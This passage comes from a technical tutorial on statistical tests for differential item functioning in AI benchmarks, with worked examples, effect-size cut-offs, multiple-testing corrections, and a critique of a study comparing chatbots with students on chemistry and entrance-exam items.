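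The analyst fits the equation three times, first with ability only, then with the group term, then with both. Twice the gain in log-likelihood at each step is a chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom. For the invented item, with the three bands scored −1, 0 and 1, the results are:

| Terms in the equation | Log-likelihood | Chi-square for the added term | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −70.38 | – | – |
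| Ability and group | −68.27 | 4.22 | 0.04 |
| Ability, group and ability × group | −68.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The group coefficient is −0.85, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.35 in favour of the reference group, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel estimate to two decimals. The logistic odds ratio converts to the delta scale in the same way (Monahan, McHorney and colleagues, 2007), so analysts can use the ETS categories with either test. The lower p-value comes mainly from leaving out the continuity correction, so it is not extra evidence of DIF.

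The same statistical test gives a much clearer result with a large sample. Briggs analysed a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On item 20, 16% of the female and 28% of the male students answered correctly. The group term had a chi-square of 18.5 (p < 0.0001), which is strong evidence of uniform DIF. The interaction term had a chi-square of only 0.002, so there was no evidence of non-uniform DIF.

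With very small groups, ordinary logistic regression can break down for the same reason as Mantel-Haenszel. If all 11 Anthropic models pass an item and some equally able OpenAI models fail, the fit keeps improving as the group coefficient grows. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* therefore used a ridge penalty, which pulls large coefficients towards zero. The penalty keeps the estimates finite, but it also shrinks them when the DIF is real, and the usual chi-square p-values no longer apply.

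### When the curves cross

In a second invented item, the bands again have 20 AI models from each group, but ability makes much more difference in the focal group:

| Band | Reference models that pass | Focal models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |
| Middle | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| High | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |

Both sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula are now 6.8, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and delta is 0. The focal group does 25 points worse in the low band and 25 points better in the high band, and the differences cancel.

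Logistic regression detects the DIF. The group term is zero, but the interaction has a chi-square of 6.45 (p = 0.01). The test is not very sensitive with a pool of this size, though. Although the focal curve is more than four times as steep as the reference curve, the p-value would have been 0.049 if 4 and 16 focal models had passed instead of 3 and 17.

An analyst who prefers to keep the bands can add the Breslow-Day test, which tests whether the odds ratio is the same in all of them. Its statistic is $\sum_k (A_k-E_k)^2/\text{Var}_k$, where $E_k$ and $\text{Var}_k$ are the expected count and its variance if every band had the common odds ratio. For this item, the statistic is 6.27 (p = 0.04, two degrees of freedom). The test is less sensitive here than the logistic interaction because it covers any variation between bands, while the interaction tests specifically for a steady change with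 ability.

### Comparing fitted response models

IRT methods estimate an item's curve in each group and compare the curves. They all need anchor items or another assumption that puts the groups on one scale.

Lord's chi-square test compares the item's parameters. Under the Rasch response model there is only difficulty, and with standard errors $s_R$ and $s_F$ the statistic is

$$Q_j=\frac{(b_{jR}-b_{jF})^2}{s_{R}^2+s_{F}^2}$$

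With 50 AI models in each group and a standard error of 0.28 for each difficulty, a one-unit difference in difficulty gives a $Q$ of 6.38 (p = 0.01), and a half-unit difference gives 1.59 (p = 0.21).

Under the two- or three-parameter response model, Lord's test compares all the parameters together. If $\mathbf v_R$ and $\mathbf v_F$ list the item's estimates in the two groups, and $\Sigma_R$ and $\Sigma_F$ contain their variances and covariances,

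$$Q_j=(\mathbf v_R-\mathbf v_F)^\top(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_F)^{-1}(\mathbf v_R-\mathbf v_F)$$

There is one degree of freedom for each parameter. This version detects both uniform and non-uniform DIF.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* in effect uses the Rasch version of Lord's test. It fits a difficulty for each item in English and in another language, adjusts the scale with anchor items, and divides the remaining shift in difficulty by its standard error. About 100 AI models answered each benchmark in every language, but the formula above assumes that separate groups answered the two versions. When the same models answer both, the analyst should account for the correlation between their answers to the two versions.

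The likelihood-ratio test compares two fits of the whole benchmark. The compact fit gives item $j$ the same parameters in both groups, and the augmented fit lets them differ. The statistic is

$$G^2_j=2(\ln L_{\text{augmented}}-\ln L_{\text{compact}})$$

If the log-likelihood rises from −10,000 to −9,996, $G^2$ is 8. The p-value is then 0.005 if only difficulty was free to differ and 0.02 if discrimination was too. The test does not depend on estimated standard errors, which are often inaccurate in small samples, but it requires a separate augmented fit for each item. A 500-item benchmark therefore takes 501 fits if the anchors stay the same.

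Raju's method measures the area between the two curves:

$$\text{signed area}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(P_R(\theta)-P_F(\theta)\big)\,d\theta, \qquad \text{unsigned area}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big|P_R(\theta)-P_F(\theta)\big|\,d\theta$$

Under the Rasch model, the signed area is the difference in an item's difficulty between the two groups. Dividing it by its standard error gives a statistic $Z$ whose square is Lord's $Q$, so the two tests always agree under this model, but they can disagree when an item's discrimination differs between the groups. If an item has difficulty 0 in both groups but discrimination 1 in one and 2 in the other, the signed area is zero and the unsigned area is 0.69.

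The area is helpful for describing an effect because it has the same units as ability. But if the groups have different guessing parameters, the curves never meet at low ability and the area is infinite. The integral also includes parts of the scale where there may be no AI models.

All these methods rely on good curve estimates in each group, which small samples may not provide. *Checking Equity* fitted a three-parameter response model to the answers of 246 men and had to remove one hard item with unusually large standard errors to get a good fit. The HarmBench study used simpler tests because nobody had shown that separate item estimates and anchor selection work with groups of 21 and 11 AI models. It acknowledges that small, related groups cause problems for the simpler tests too.

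### SIBTEST and sets of items

SIBTEST, short for "simultaneous item bias test", builds on an older method called standardization. Standardization averages the gap in pass rates over the ability bands:

$$\text{STD}=\sum_k w_k(P_{Fk}-P_{Rk})$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of the focal group in band $k$. For the first invented item, the focal group is behind by 15, 20 and 15 percentage points, so STD is −0.17. STD is easier to interpret than an odds ratio, but researchers have not derived its distribution when there is no DIF, so they usually use it to measure the size of DIF rather than to test for significance.

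SIBTEST reverses the sign, adds a standard error and allows the analyst to test a whole set of items:

$$\hat\beta_U=\sum_kw_k(\bar Y_{Rk}-\bar Y_{Fk}), \qquad B=\frac{\hat\beta_U}{\text{SE}(\hat\beta_U)}$$

$\bar Y$ is the average number of items passed in the suspect set. For the single invented item, $\hat\beta_U$ is 0.17, its standard error is 0.08, and $B$ is about 2.0, which is again close to the borderline.

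Testing items as a set helps when each item's effect is small. With the same pool, an item with a gap of eight percentage points would have a $B$ of about 1, too small to notice. Ten such items would have a combined gap of 0.8 items. If answers are independent at equal ability, the standard error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 0.26, so $B$ rises to about 3. An analyst who suspects that LaTeX is a spurious feature could match AI models on their scores on items without LaTeX, then test all the LaTeX items together. The analyst has to choose the set by content, because picking the ten items with the largest observed gaps would produce a high $B$ by chance.

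SIBTEST also corrects for errors in the matching score. As with the rest score, among models with the same score, those from the stronger group are more likely to have done unusually badly. SIBTEST uses the score's reliability to estimate this error in each group, then adjusts the groups' results to the same estimated true score. The correction matters most when there are few matching items. The standard version can still miss crossing DIF because positive and negative gaps cancel, but a modified version is designed for that case.

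These tests can also handle more than two groups. Comparing four developers in pairs takes six tests per item, whereas the generalized Mantel-Haenszel and generalized Lord tests compare all four at once. Magis and colleagues note that pairwise tests usually detect less DIF than a single joint test. Once the joint test has flagged an item, pairwise comparisons can show which developers differ on it.

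### Measuring the size of DIF

A p-value depends on the number of AI models as well as the amount of DIF. Testers therefore also look at effect size, often using three categories from ETS. Maeda and Lu give the full rules, which include a size condition and a significance condition:

| Category | Size of $\Delta_{MH}$ | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 in absolute value | Or not significantly different from 0, whatever its size |
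| B, intermediate | At least 1 | Significantly different from 0, but does not meet both conditions for C |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | Significantly greater than 1 in absolute value |

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, and a delta of 1.5 to a ratio of 1.89. If half of the reference models at some ability level pass an item, about 40% of equally able focal models pass it when delta is 1, and about 35% when delta is 1.5.

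The first invented item has a delta of −2.0, well beyond the minimum size for category C. But the corrected test gives p = 0.07, so the item belongs in category A. That category's label, "negligible", is a poor description here because the effect might be very large. If the pass rates stayed the same, the item would move to B with about 140 AI models and to C with about 320.

Briggs's mathematics test shows that small differences can be significant in a large sample. With 1,500 students, eight of the 31 items had significant DIF at the 5% level, but five of the eight had a delta below 1. The size condition keeps such small differences from getting too much attention, but the significance condition causes large differences to be missed in small samples.

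For logistic regression, the usual measure is the increase in Nagelkerke's $R^2$ when the group terms enter the equation. This is a version of explained variance for pass/fail data. If $L_0$ is the likelihood of an equation without ability or group, $L$ that of the fitted equation, and $n$ the number of AI models,

$$R^2=\frac{1-(L_0/L)^{2/n}}{1-L_0^{2/n}}$$

For the first item, $R^2$ rises from 0.256 with ability alone to 0.293 with the group term, an increase of 0.037. Zumbo and Thomas had proposed much higher cut-offs for this increase than Jodoin and Gierl (2001) later derived from the SIBTEST categories. Magis and colleagues list both, along with cut-offs for the other measures:

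| Measure (absolute value) | Moderate from | Large from | First invented item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS delta, size only | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0, large |
| Standardized difference in pass rates | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17, large |
| SIBTEST $\hat\beta_U$ | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.17, large |
| Increase in $R^2$, Jodoin and Gierl | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.037, moderate |
| Increase in $R^2$, Zumbo and Thomas | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.037, negligible |

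The same 120 responses show large, moderate or negligible DIF depending on the scale. For the crossing item, delta and the standardized difference are both zero, but the increase in $R^2$ is 0.061.

Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, compared 15 measures in simulations. Many were almost interchangeable, so agreement between several of them is not independent evidence. They recommend reporting delta, McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, and one signed measure, which is Raju's signed area for the Rasch response model and the standardized difference in pass rates for the two-parameter response model. The recommendation concerns uniform DIF. Their smallest simulated sample had 250 respondents, which is more than many pools of AI models contain.

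### Why human cut-offs need not suit AI models

The ETS rules help exam developers decide whether to use an item, usually with far more test-takers than an AI benchmark has. With 50 AI models in each group, the standard error of delta is at least about 0.94. An item then needs a delta beyond 1.8 to leave category A and about 2.5 to reach C, so the official limits of 1 and 1.5 hardly matter. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012), ETS's re-examination of its own rules, considers how strict they should be and how many test-takers they require.

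The $R^2$ cut-offs, on the other hand, depend on how widely ability varies. In the first invented item, one step between ability bands changes the log-odds of success by about 1.3. If it changed them by 3, as it might in a pool that mixes tiny and frontier models, ability would explain much more of the variance. The same DIF of 0.85 in log-odds would then raise $R^2$ by 0.014 instead of 0.037, and the item's label would change from moderate to negligible, even though the item would be just as unequal for models of equal ability.

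Jodoin and Gierl found that requiring a minimum effect size can greatly reduce false flags in large samples but makes real DIF harder to detect. Most AI evaluators would lose power to detect real DIF and gain little in return, because their samples are too small for trivial differences to become statistically significant.

Small effects on many items can change a ranking. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 items each favour one developer's models by 0.4 in log-odds. Each of these items has a delta of 0.94, which puts it in category A. But if one of those models would otherwise have a 50% chance on each item, the DIF adds about six points to its total score, which is more than the gap between many leaderboard positions.

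An evaluator can choose a more relevant limit by working out how much DIF would change the conclusion. If a one-point shift in the total score matters, the combined effect of the suspected items should be below one point. Confidence intervals for each item and for the set are then more informative than a letter category.

### Partial credit

Many AI benchmarks give partial credit, for example for passing some of a program's tests or for a mostly correct answer. The simplest measure of DIF for such scores compares the groups' average scores, $m_{Fk}$ and $m_{Rk}$, at equal ability:

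$$\text{SMD}=\sum_kw_k(m_{Fk}-m_{Rk}), \qquad \text{ES}=\frac{\text{SMD}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

SMD stands for standardized mean difference. $w_k$ is again the share of the focal group in band $k$, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation of the item scores within the groups. Maeda and Lu use 0.17 as the lower limit for category B and 0.25 for C. The difference must also differ significantly from zero.

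Converting graded scores to pass or fail can hide DIF. Suppose 60 AI models in each group, all of equal ability, receive these scores:

| Score | Reference models | Focal models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 24 |

If only a full score counts as a pass, half of each group passes and the odds ratio is 1. If 0.75 is enough, 90% of the reference models and 60% of the focal models pass, and the odds ratio is 6. The average graded score is 0.80 for the reference models and 0.575 for the focal models, which gives an ES of −0.57 (p about 0.003) and puts the item in category C.

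The HarmBench audit used the strict rule, passing only top-graded responses. The researchers had a reason to avoid a graded response model, which would have required estimating a separate difficulty for each step on the scale from the same small pool. But the strict rule counts a nearly perfect refusal and full compliance as the same failure. Repeating the simpler tests with a lower pass mark, or using the average difference, would show whether the results depend on this rule.

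Ordinal logistic regression is another option. For each possible score $s$ above the lowest,

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_i\ge s)}{P(Y_i<s)}=\alpha_s+\beta_1S_i+\beta_2g_i+\beta_3S_ig_i$$

The equation uses every grade and can test for uniform and non-uniform DIF. It assumes that the group difference is the same at each step of the scale. This is false in the example, where the odds ratio is 6 for reaching 0.75 and 1 for reaching a full score, so an analyst should look at the separate steps as well as the fitted coefficients. Briggs describes a program, lordif, that combines this regression with IRT ability estimates and merges grades that too few test-takers received. The current version of *difR*, the R package that Magis and colleagues introduced for pass/fail items, also covers graded and continuous scores.

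### Repeated runs

An AI model that samples its answers may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose that, at equal ability, reference-group models pass an item in nine of ten runs and focal-group models pass it in six. Scoring by majority vote gives every model a pass and hides this difference. Logistic regression can preserve the difference by using each model's number of passes out of ten.

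The analyst should still treat each AI model as one test-taker. For example, suppose the chance of success on an item varies among equally able AI models with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 0.5. The variance of one model's observed pass rate over $r$ runs is

$$0.04+\frac{0.21}{r}$$

More runs reduce the second part but not the first, which comes from differences between models. With 20 runs each, the variance is 0.05. An analyst who counted the runs as 20 independent AI models would calculate 0.0125 and get a standard error half as large as it should be. Clustering standard errors by AI model avoids this mistake.

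Some evaluations record the probability that an AI model assigns to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu show how to combine these probabilities with pass/fail results and counts from repeated runs in one two-parameter response model. In their simulations, adding 50 AI models with probability scores to 100 with pass/fail scores gave slightly better item estimates than adding 100 more with pass/fail scores. Adding a few models with pass/fail scores to a sample with probability scores could make the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier pass/fail scores equal weight.

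The simulations assume that both kinds of score have the same expected value, which may not be true of real data. For example, an AI model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of three others 20% scores 0.4 by probability and 1 by its top choice. On MMLU, Takayama and Shimizu found that converting probabilities to top choices brought one leaderboard's average scores much closer to another's. A DIF analysis should therefore use the same kind of score for both groups.

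### Choosing a test

The figure of 500 in the table below is the recommendation that *Checking Equity* cites for the three-parameter response model. The other sizes are rough guides based on the standard errors above, and pools of closely related AI models need to be larger. If the analyst does not know which type of DIF to expect, logistic regression with both group terms is a reasonable default for pass/fail scores.

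| AI models per group | Type of score | DIF expected | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | Pass/fail | Uniform | Mantel-Haenszel with a few bands and cut-offs from simulated data; only very large DIF is detectable |
| 10 to 30 | Pass/fail | Non-uniform | Penalized logistic regression, for exploration only |
| 30 to 100 | Pass/fail | Uniform | Mantel-Haenszel or logistic regression |
| 30 to 100 | Pass/fail | Non-uniform | Logistic regression with an ability-by-group term; only large differences in slope are detectable |
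| 30 or more | Pass/fail, with a set of items chosen in advance | Small, in the same direction | SIBTEST on the whole set |
| 100 or more | Pass/fail | Uniform | Lord's test or the likelihood-ratio test with the Rasch response model |
| Several hundred; 500 for three parameters | Pass/fail | Non-uniform | Lord's test or the likelihood-ratio test, with Raju's unsigned area to describe the size |
| 30 or more | Partial credit | Uniform | Standardized mean difference |
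| 100 or more | Partial credit | Non-uniform | Ordinal logistic regression |
| 30 or more | Repeated runs | Either | Logistic regression on success counts, with standard errors clustered by AI model |

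## Telling real flags from false ones

A DIF test can flag an item even when equally able AI models from both groups have the same chance of passing it. Random variation causes some of these false flags. Others come from matching models poorly on ability or from items that nearly every model passes. The cause most specific to AI is counting related models, or repeated runs of the same model, as independent test-takers.

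### Hundreds of tests at once

At the 5% level, a test flags about one in 20 items that have no DIF, so a 400-item benchmark with no DIF produces about 20 false flags on average. A single analysis can produce considerably more, because the same AI models answer every item and an unusual mix of models in one group can push many items over the threshold together.

*Family-wise* control limits the chance of any false flag in the whole analysis. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/400 = 0.000125. Holm's method uses that threshold for the smallest p-value, 0.05/399 for the next and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It never flags fewer items than Bonferroni, but with 400 items it rarely flags more.

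*False discovery* control limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{400}$$

where $k$ is its position in the list. That item and all those before it get flags.

Suppose 40 of the 400 items have DIF and each group has 50 AI models, so that the standard error on each item is about 0.4. On average, the three rules would give roughly these results:

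| Rule | Real flags if DIF is 0.8 | False flags | Real flags if DIF is 1.5 | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | 21 | 18 | 39 | 18 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2 | 0 | 33 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

For large DIF, false discovery control is clearly the best of the three. For DIF of 0.8, nearly half the flags on the uncorrected list are false and the corrected lists are nearly empty, and only a larger pool of AI models would help. If people will read every flagged item anyway, false discovery control is strict enough, because a false flag wastes a few minutes of their time. Publishing a claim that a particular item favours one developer requires family-wise control.

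The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst made. Comparing four developers in pairs on 400 items takes 2,400 tests, which are not independent because each developer's models appear in three of the six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about total scores. Six independent tests would have a 26.5% chance of at least one false positive, but when the paper simulated four AI models answering the same 400 questions, the rate for uncorrected tests was not close to 26.5%.

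### Groups of very different ability

The *reliability* of a matching score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in ability. If the reliability is $r$ and the groups' average abilities differ by $d$, AI models with the same score still differ in ability by about

$$(1-r)\,d$$

in favour of the stronger group. Suppose an analyst matches AI models on another benchmark with a reliability of 0.8, and proprietary models are 1.5 units more able than open ones. Matched models then still differ by 0.3 units, and under the Rasch response model every clean item seems to favour the proprietary models by 0.3 in log-odds.

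With 50 AI models in each group, this raises the rate of false flags from 5% to about 12%, and with 500 in each group, to about 65%. A larger pool makes the problem worse because the test becomes precise enough to detect the error in the matching.

Analysts can recognise this error by the direction of the flags, nearly all of which favour the stronger group. When they match on the total score, however, the errors have to cancel across the benchmark, so sharply discriminating items appear to favour the stronger group and weakly discriminating items the weaker group. Plotting each item's estimated DIF against its discrimination can reveal this pattern.

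A moderate ability gap between groups need not produce many false flags. In *Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data*, Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter (2024) simulated a 20-item test with a focal group 0.75 units less able than the reference group. The Mantel-Haenszel test, with purification, falsely flagged only 3.6% to 4.6% of the clean items. And a benchmark of several hundred items usually measures ability much more reliably than a 20-item test.

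### Empty ability bands

A long benchmark does not help if the groups hardly overlap in ability. If most strong AI models are proprietary and most weak ones are open, many ability bands contain only one group, and the Mantel-Haenszel result depends on the few models in the middle bands.

Logistic regression uses all the AI models, but it has to extend each group's curve into the range where that group has no members. This can create false non-uniform DIF. Take a multiple-choice item with difficulty 0, discrimination 1 and a 25% chance of a lucky guess, the same for both groups:

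| Ability | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 29% | 45% | 80% | 96% |
| Log-odds | −0.92 | −0.19 | 1.38 | 3.30 |

If the open models all have abilities between −3 and −1, their log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.36 per unit of ability. If the proprietary models lie between 1 and 3, theirs rise by 0.96. Logistic regression assumes that log-odds rise in a straight line with ability, so it fits a line more than two and a half times as steep for the proprietary models, even though the item has no DIF.

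Before testing anything, the analyst should plot the two groups' abilities, keep only the AI models in the range where the groups overlap, and count them. If only a dozen remain, there are too few for the comparison.

### Items that nearly every AI model passes

On a saturated item, the result depends on a handful of failures. Suppose all 50 reference models and 46 of 50 equally able focal models pass. A likelihood-ratio test gives a chi-square of 5.7 (p = 0.02), while the Mantel-Haenszel test with its continuity correction gives 2.3 (p = 0.13). The second result is more trustworthy because the chi-square approximation is poor with only four failures.

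Requiring a minimum effect size does not always prevent such flags. McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$ is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the fitted equation and $L_0$ that of an equation without ability or group. When nearly everyone passes, the outcome is easy to predict and $\ln L_0$ is already close to zero. A small absolute improvement is then a large relative one. The four failures raise $R^2$ by 0.17, far above the usual cut-off of 0.035.

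Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all their AI models had the same result, because such items contain no information about differences between models. Items that only one or two models fail are nearly as uninformative. Whole datasets can be nearly uninformative for the same reason. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* analysed only HarmBench because the other three refusal datasets in the safety leaderboard it used had average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

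### Twenty copies of six chatbots

Suppose an analyst runs six chatbots 20 times each and compares the 120 results with those of a large group of students. For a given item, the correlation between two runs of the same chatbot, beyond what its ability predicts, is 0.8. A chatbot that gets the item right once will then nearly always get it right. If $m$ is the number of runs per chatbot and $\rho$ the correlation, the *design effect* shows how much larger the variance of the group's average is than it would be with independent test-takers:

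$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.8 = 16.2$$

Dividing 120 by 16.2 gives an effective sample size of 7.4. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 7.5, but adding six more unrelated chatbots would double it.

If an analyst wants to draw a conclusion about chatbots in general but treats the 120 runs as independent test-takers, the standard error will be about one quarter of its proper size. A test at the nominal 5% level would then flag about 60% of clean items. The 120 runs measure fairly precisely how these six chatbots behave, but the six may differ from other chatbots by chance.

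Correlated answers have also reduced the effective sample size in other AI studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when AI models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.171. Its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

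AI models can also be partial copies of one another. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a two-parameter response model and compared the residuals of 276 pairs of AI models. The two pairs with the most similar residuals were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 AI models. Of the 93 models that had a relative in the sample, 56 gave answers most similar to those of a relative, compared with 43 expected without any family resemblance.

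Neither result gives the correlation required for the formula, but even a modest correlation produces many more false flags. If each group contains 50 AI models from ten families of five, and models in the same family correlate at 0.3, each group provides only as much information as about 23 independent models. The rate of false flags then rises from 5% to about 19%, or 75 items out of 400.

### When relatedness does no harm

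Whether relatedness among models causes false flags depends on how the groups being compared are distributed across model families. Svetina Valdivia and colleagues simulated people in 10 or 30 clusters, such as schools, with similar ability within each cluster. The ordinary Mantel-Haenszel test ignores clusters, yet the reported averages for clean items falsely flagged were never above 6.1%. A multilevel version designed for clustered data falsely flagged up to 26%.

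But each of their clusters contained members of both groups, as a school contains boys and girls. Anything the members of a cluster share then affects both groups alike and mostly cancels out. They also simulated clusters whose members were similar in ability, not in their reactions to particular items, and matching on ability removes that similarity. *Assessment of Differential Item Functioning in Health-Related Outcomes* simulates both a grouping such as gender, which divides each cluster, and a grouping such as type of school, which puts each whole cluster in one group.

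Comparing developers is like comparing types of school, because every family of AI models belongs to one developer. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions is like comparing boys with girls, because each family includes both. *Who Gets Named* applies the same logic to prompts. It widens the uncertainty when comparing one set of prompts with another, but not when comparing AI models that all answered the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes that comparison more precise.

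### Trying the analysis on data with a known answer

Preston Botter's *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026) lists eight open problems in applying psychometrics to benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which Botter co-wrote, cites three of them as reasons for caution. Two concern the graded response models that the audit avoided, and the third is testing for DIF when groups are small and their members are related.

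Until someone solves these problems, the analyst can at least find out how often a given procedure fails on data like the data at hand. Simulated data without DIF show the rate of false flags:

1. Fit a response model with one curve per item to the real response matrix.
2. Use the fitted chances of success to generate, say, 1,000 new matrices with the same AI models, items and group labels.
3. Run the whole analysis on each matrix, including the matching and any purification.
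4. Count the flags. All of them are false.

For family-wise control, the analyst can base the cut-off on the largest statistic in each matrix, as the HarmBench audit did.

This is only as reliable as the fitted response model. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulation conditions with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six language-model benchmarks. Estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results for items when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, reports their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. It also follows their advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model and check how accurately its parameters are recovered.

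The basic simulation also treats AI models as independent. To include relatedness, the analyst can add a term for each family on each item:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_i-b_j+u_{f(i)j}$$

Here $f(i)$ is the family of AI model $i$, and $u$ is a random number that all members of the family share on item $j$. The variance of $u$ should make models in the same family as correlated in the simulation as they are in the real data. If adding $u$ to the simulation sharply increases the number of flags, the ordinary threshold is too lenient.

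To measure power, the chance of detecting an item that really has DIF, the analyst plants DIF by making a few simulated items harder for the focal group, then counts how often the procedure flags them. With 50 independent AI models in each group and no correction for multiple tests, power is at best about 24% for a shift of half a unit and 71% for a full unit. A Bonferroni correction for 400 items reduces the 71% to 9%. Svetina Valdivia and colleagues planted shifts of these sizes in two of their 20 items. With ten clusters of 25 people, the Mantel-Haenszel test detected 56% of the smaller shifts and 98% of the larger ones.

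Without such a figure, an analysis that flags nothing is hard to interpret. In a comparison of 21 AI models with 11, for instance, an item would need DIF of about 2.9 in log-odds (an odds ratio of 17) to have an even chance of passing a Bonferroni threshold for 398 items.

### Placebo groups and whole families

A *placebo* analysis uses the real responses but replaces the real groups with random ones. Any DIF flagged between random groups is false, so the number of flags again shows how well the procedure avoids false flags. A placebo analysis doesn't need a fitted response model to generate data.

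The random groups must resemble the real ones in every respect except the one under study. If the real groups consist of whole families, the analyst has to assign whole families at random. There are 252 ways to assign ten families to two groups of five, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%. With six families there are only 20 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 10%. So even with fifty AI models, if they come from only six families, this test cannot detect DIF in a single item at the 5% level.

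To calculate a confidence interval instead, the analyst can resample by lineage, drawing whole families with replacement, recalculating the DIF, and repeating the process a few thousand times. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated research ideas, uses a similar method on 200 clusters, each containing six comparisons between the same four proposals. Resampling clusters instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but left the ranking of the AI models unchanged. With only a handful of families, this method is unreliable too, because every resample draws on the same few families.

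### The Weizmann study of chatbots and students

Zeinfeld and colleagues used a placebo analysis to check for DIF between chatbots and people. They had answers from 931 students to 22 multiple-choice questions on a high-school chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 people to 40 questions in the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Both tests included figures and formulas.

The chatbots were an older and a newer version from each of three developers: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers attached each test as a PDF, asked for a list of answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. They called the 120 answer sheets "artificial students" and sampled about ten people from the larger group for each artificial student.

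They matched people and chatbots on the rest score and dropped people whose scores lay outside the chatbots' range. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged an item if p was below 0.05 and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. Logistic regression flagged an item if the group term or the interaction had p below 0.05 and McFadden's $R^2$ also rose by at least 0.035.

For the placebo analysis, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, 50 times for each test.

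| | Chemistry, 22 items | Entrance exam, 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Items flagged by logistic regression | 10 | 10 |
| False flags in placebo data, Mantel-Haenszel | 28 of 1,100 (2.5%) | 67 of 2,000 (3.4%) |
| False flags in placebo data, logistic regression | 31 to 40 of 1,100 (about 3%) | 0 of 2,000 |

(The researchers give the number of false flags for three chemistry items only as a range.)

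The totals do not support their conclusion that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy to use alone. They based it on the method flagging many different items, several of them in 8% to 10% of the placebo runs. But a method run at the 5% significance level should flag up to 5% of clean items, and Mantel-Haenszel flagged fewer than that on both tests. Chance would also produce about this many items with high rates. At an average rate of 3.4%, three or four of the 40 exam items should get at least four false flags in 50 runs (8%), and four did.

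Logistic regression had no false flags on the entrance exam, probably because of the $R^2$ rule. If the researchers compared each placebo group with about 600 people, in line with their ratio of one to ten, an item that half of them pass needs a chi-square of about 32 to raise $R^2$ by 0.035, which almost never happens by chance. For an item that 97% pass, a chi-square of about 6 is enough. In chemistry, the items that logistic regression falsely flagged more than once were items 5 to 10, the six that more than 90% of the students had passed. Jodoin and Gierl also derived the 0.035 cut-off for a different version of $R^2$.

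Items 5, 9 and 10 had the most false flags, between 8 and 11 each in 50 runs. The researchers attributed these to low *item-total correlation*, the correlation between success on an item and the rest score. The three items had correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, below the 0.20 that test designers usually require. Items above 0.20 were stable. Their final method therefore uses logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20.

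The filter is sensible, but its success partly reflects how easy these items are, because an item that nearly everyone passes cannot correlate strongly with anything. The researchers also chose the filter after seeing which items were unstable, so it needs to be tried on another test. They calculated the correlations only from people's answers, but an item that discriminates well among students can discriminate poorly among chatbots.

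### A sign that seems to be reversed

The two tests flagged 20 items in common, ten on each exam. On all 20 they disagree about the direction, as in these chemistry items:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Mantel-Haenszel label | Logistic regression label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Favours chatbots | Favours students |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Favours chatbots | Favours students |
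| 22 | 66% | 24% | Favours chatbots | Favours students |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Favours students | Favours chatbots |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Favours students | Favours chatbots |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Favours students | Favours chatbots |

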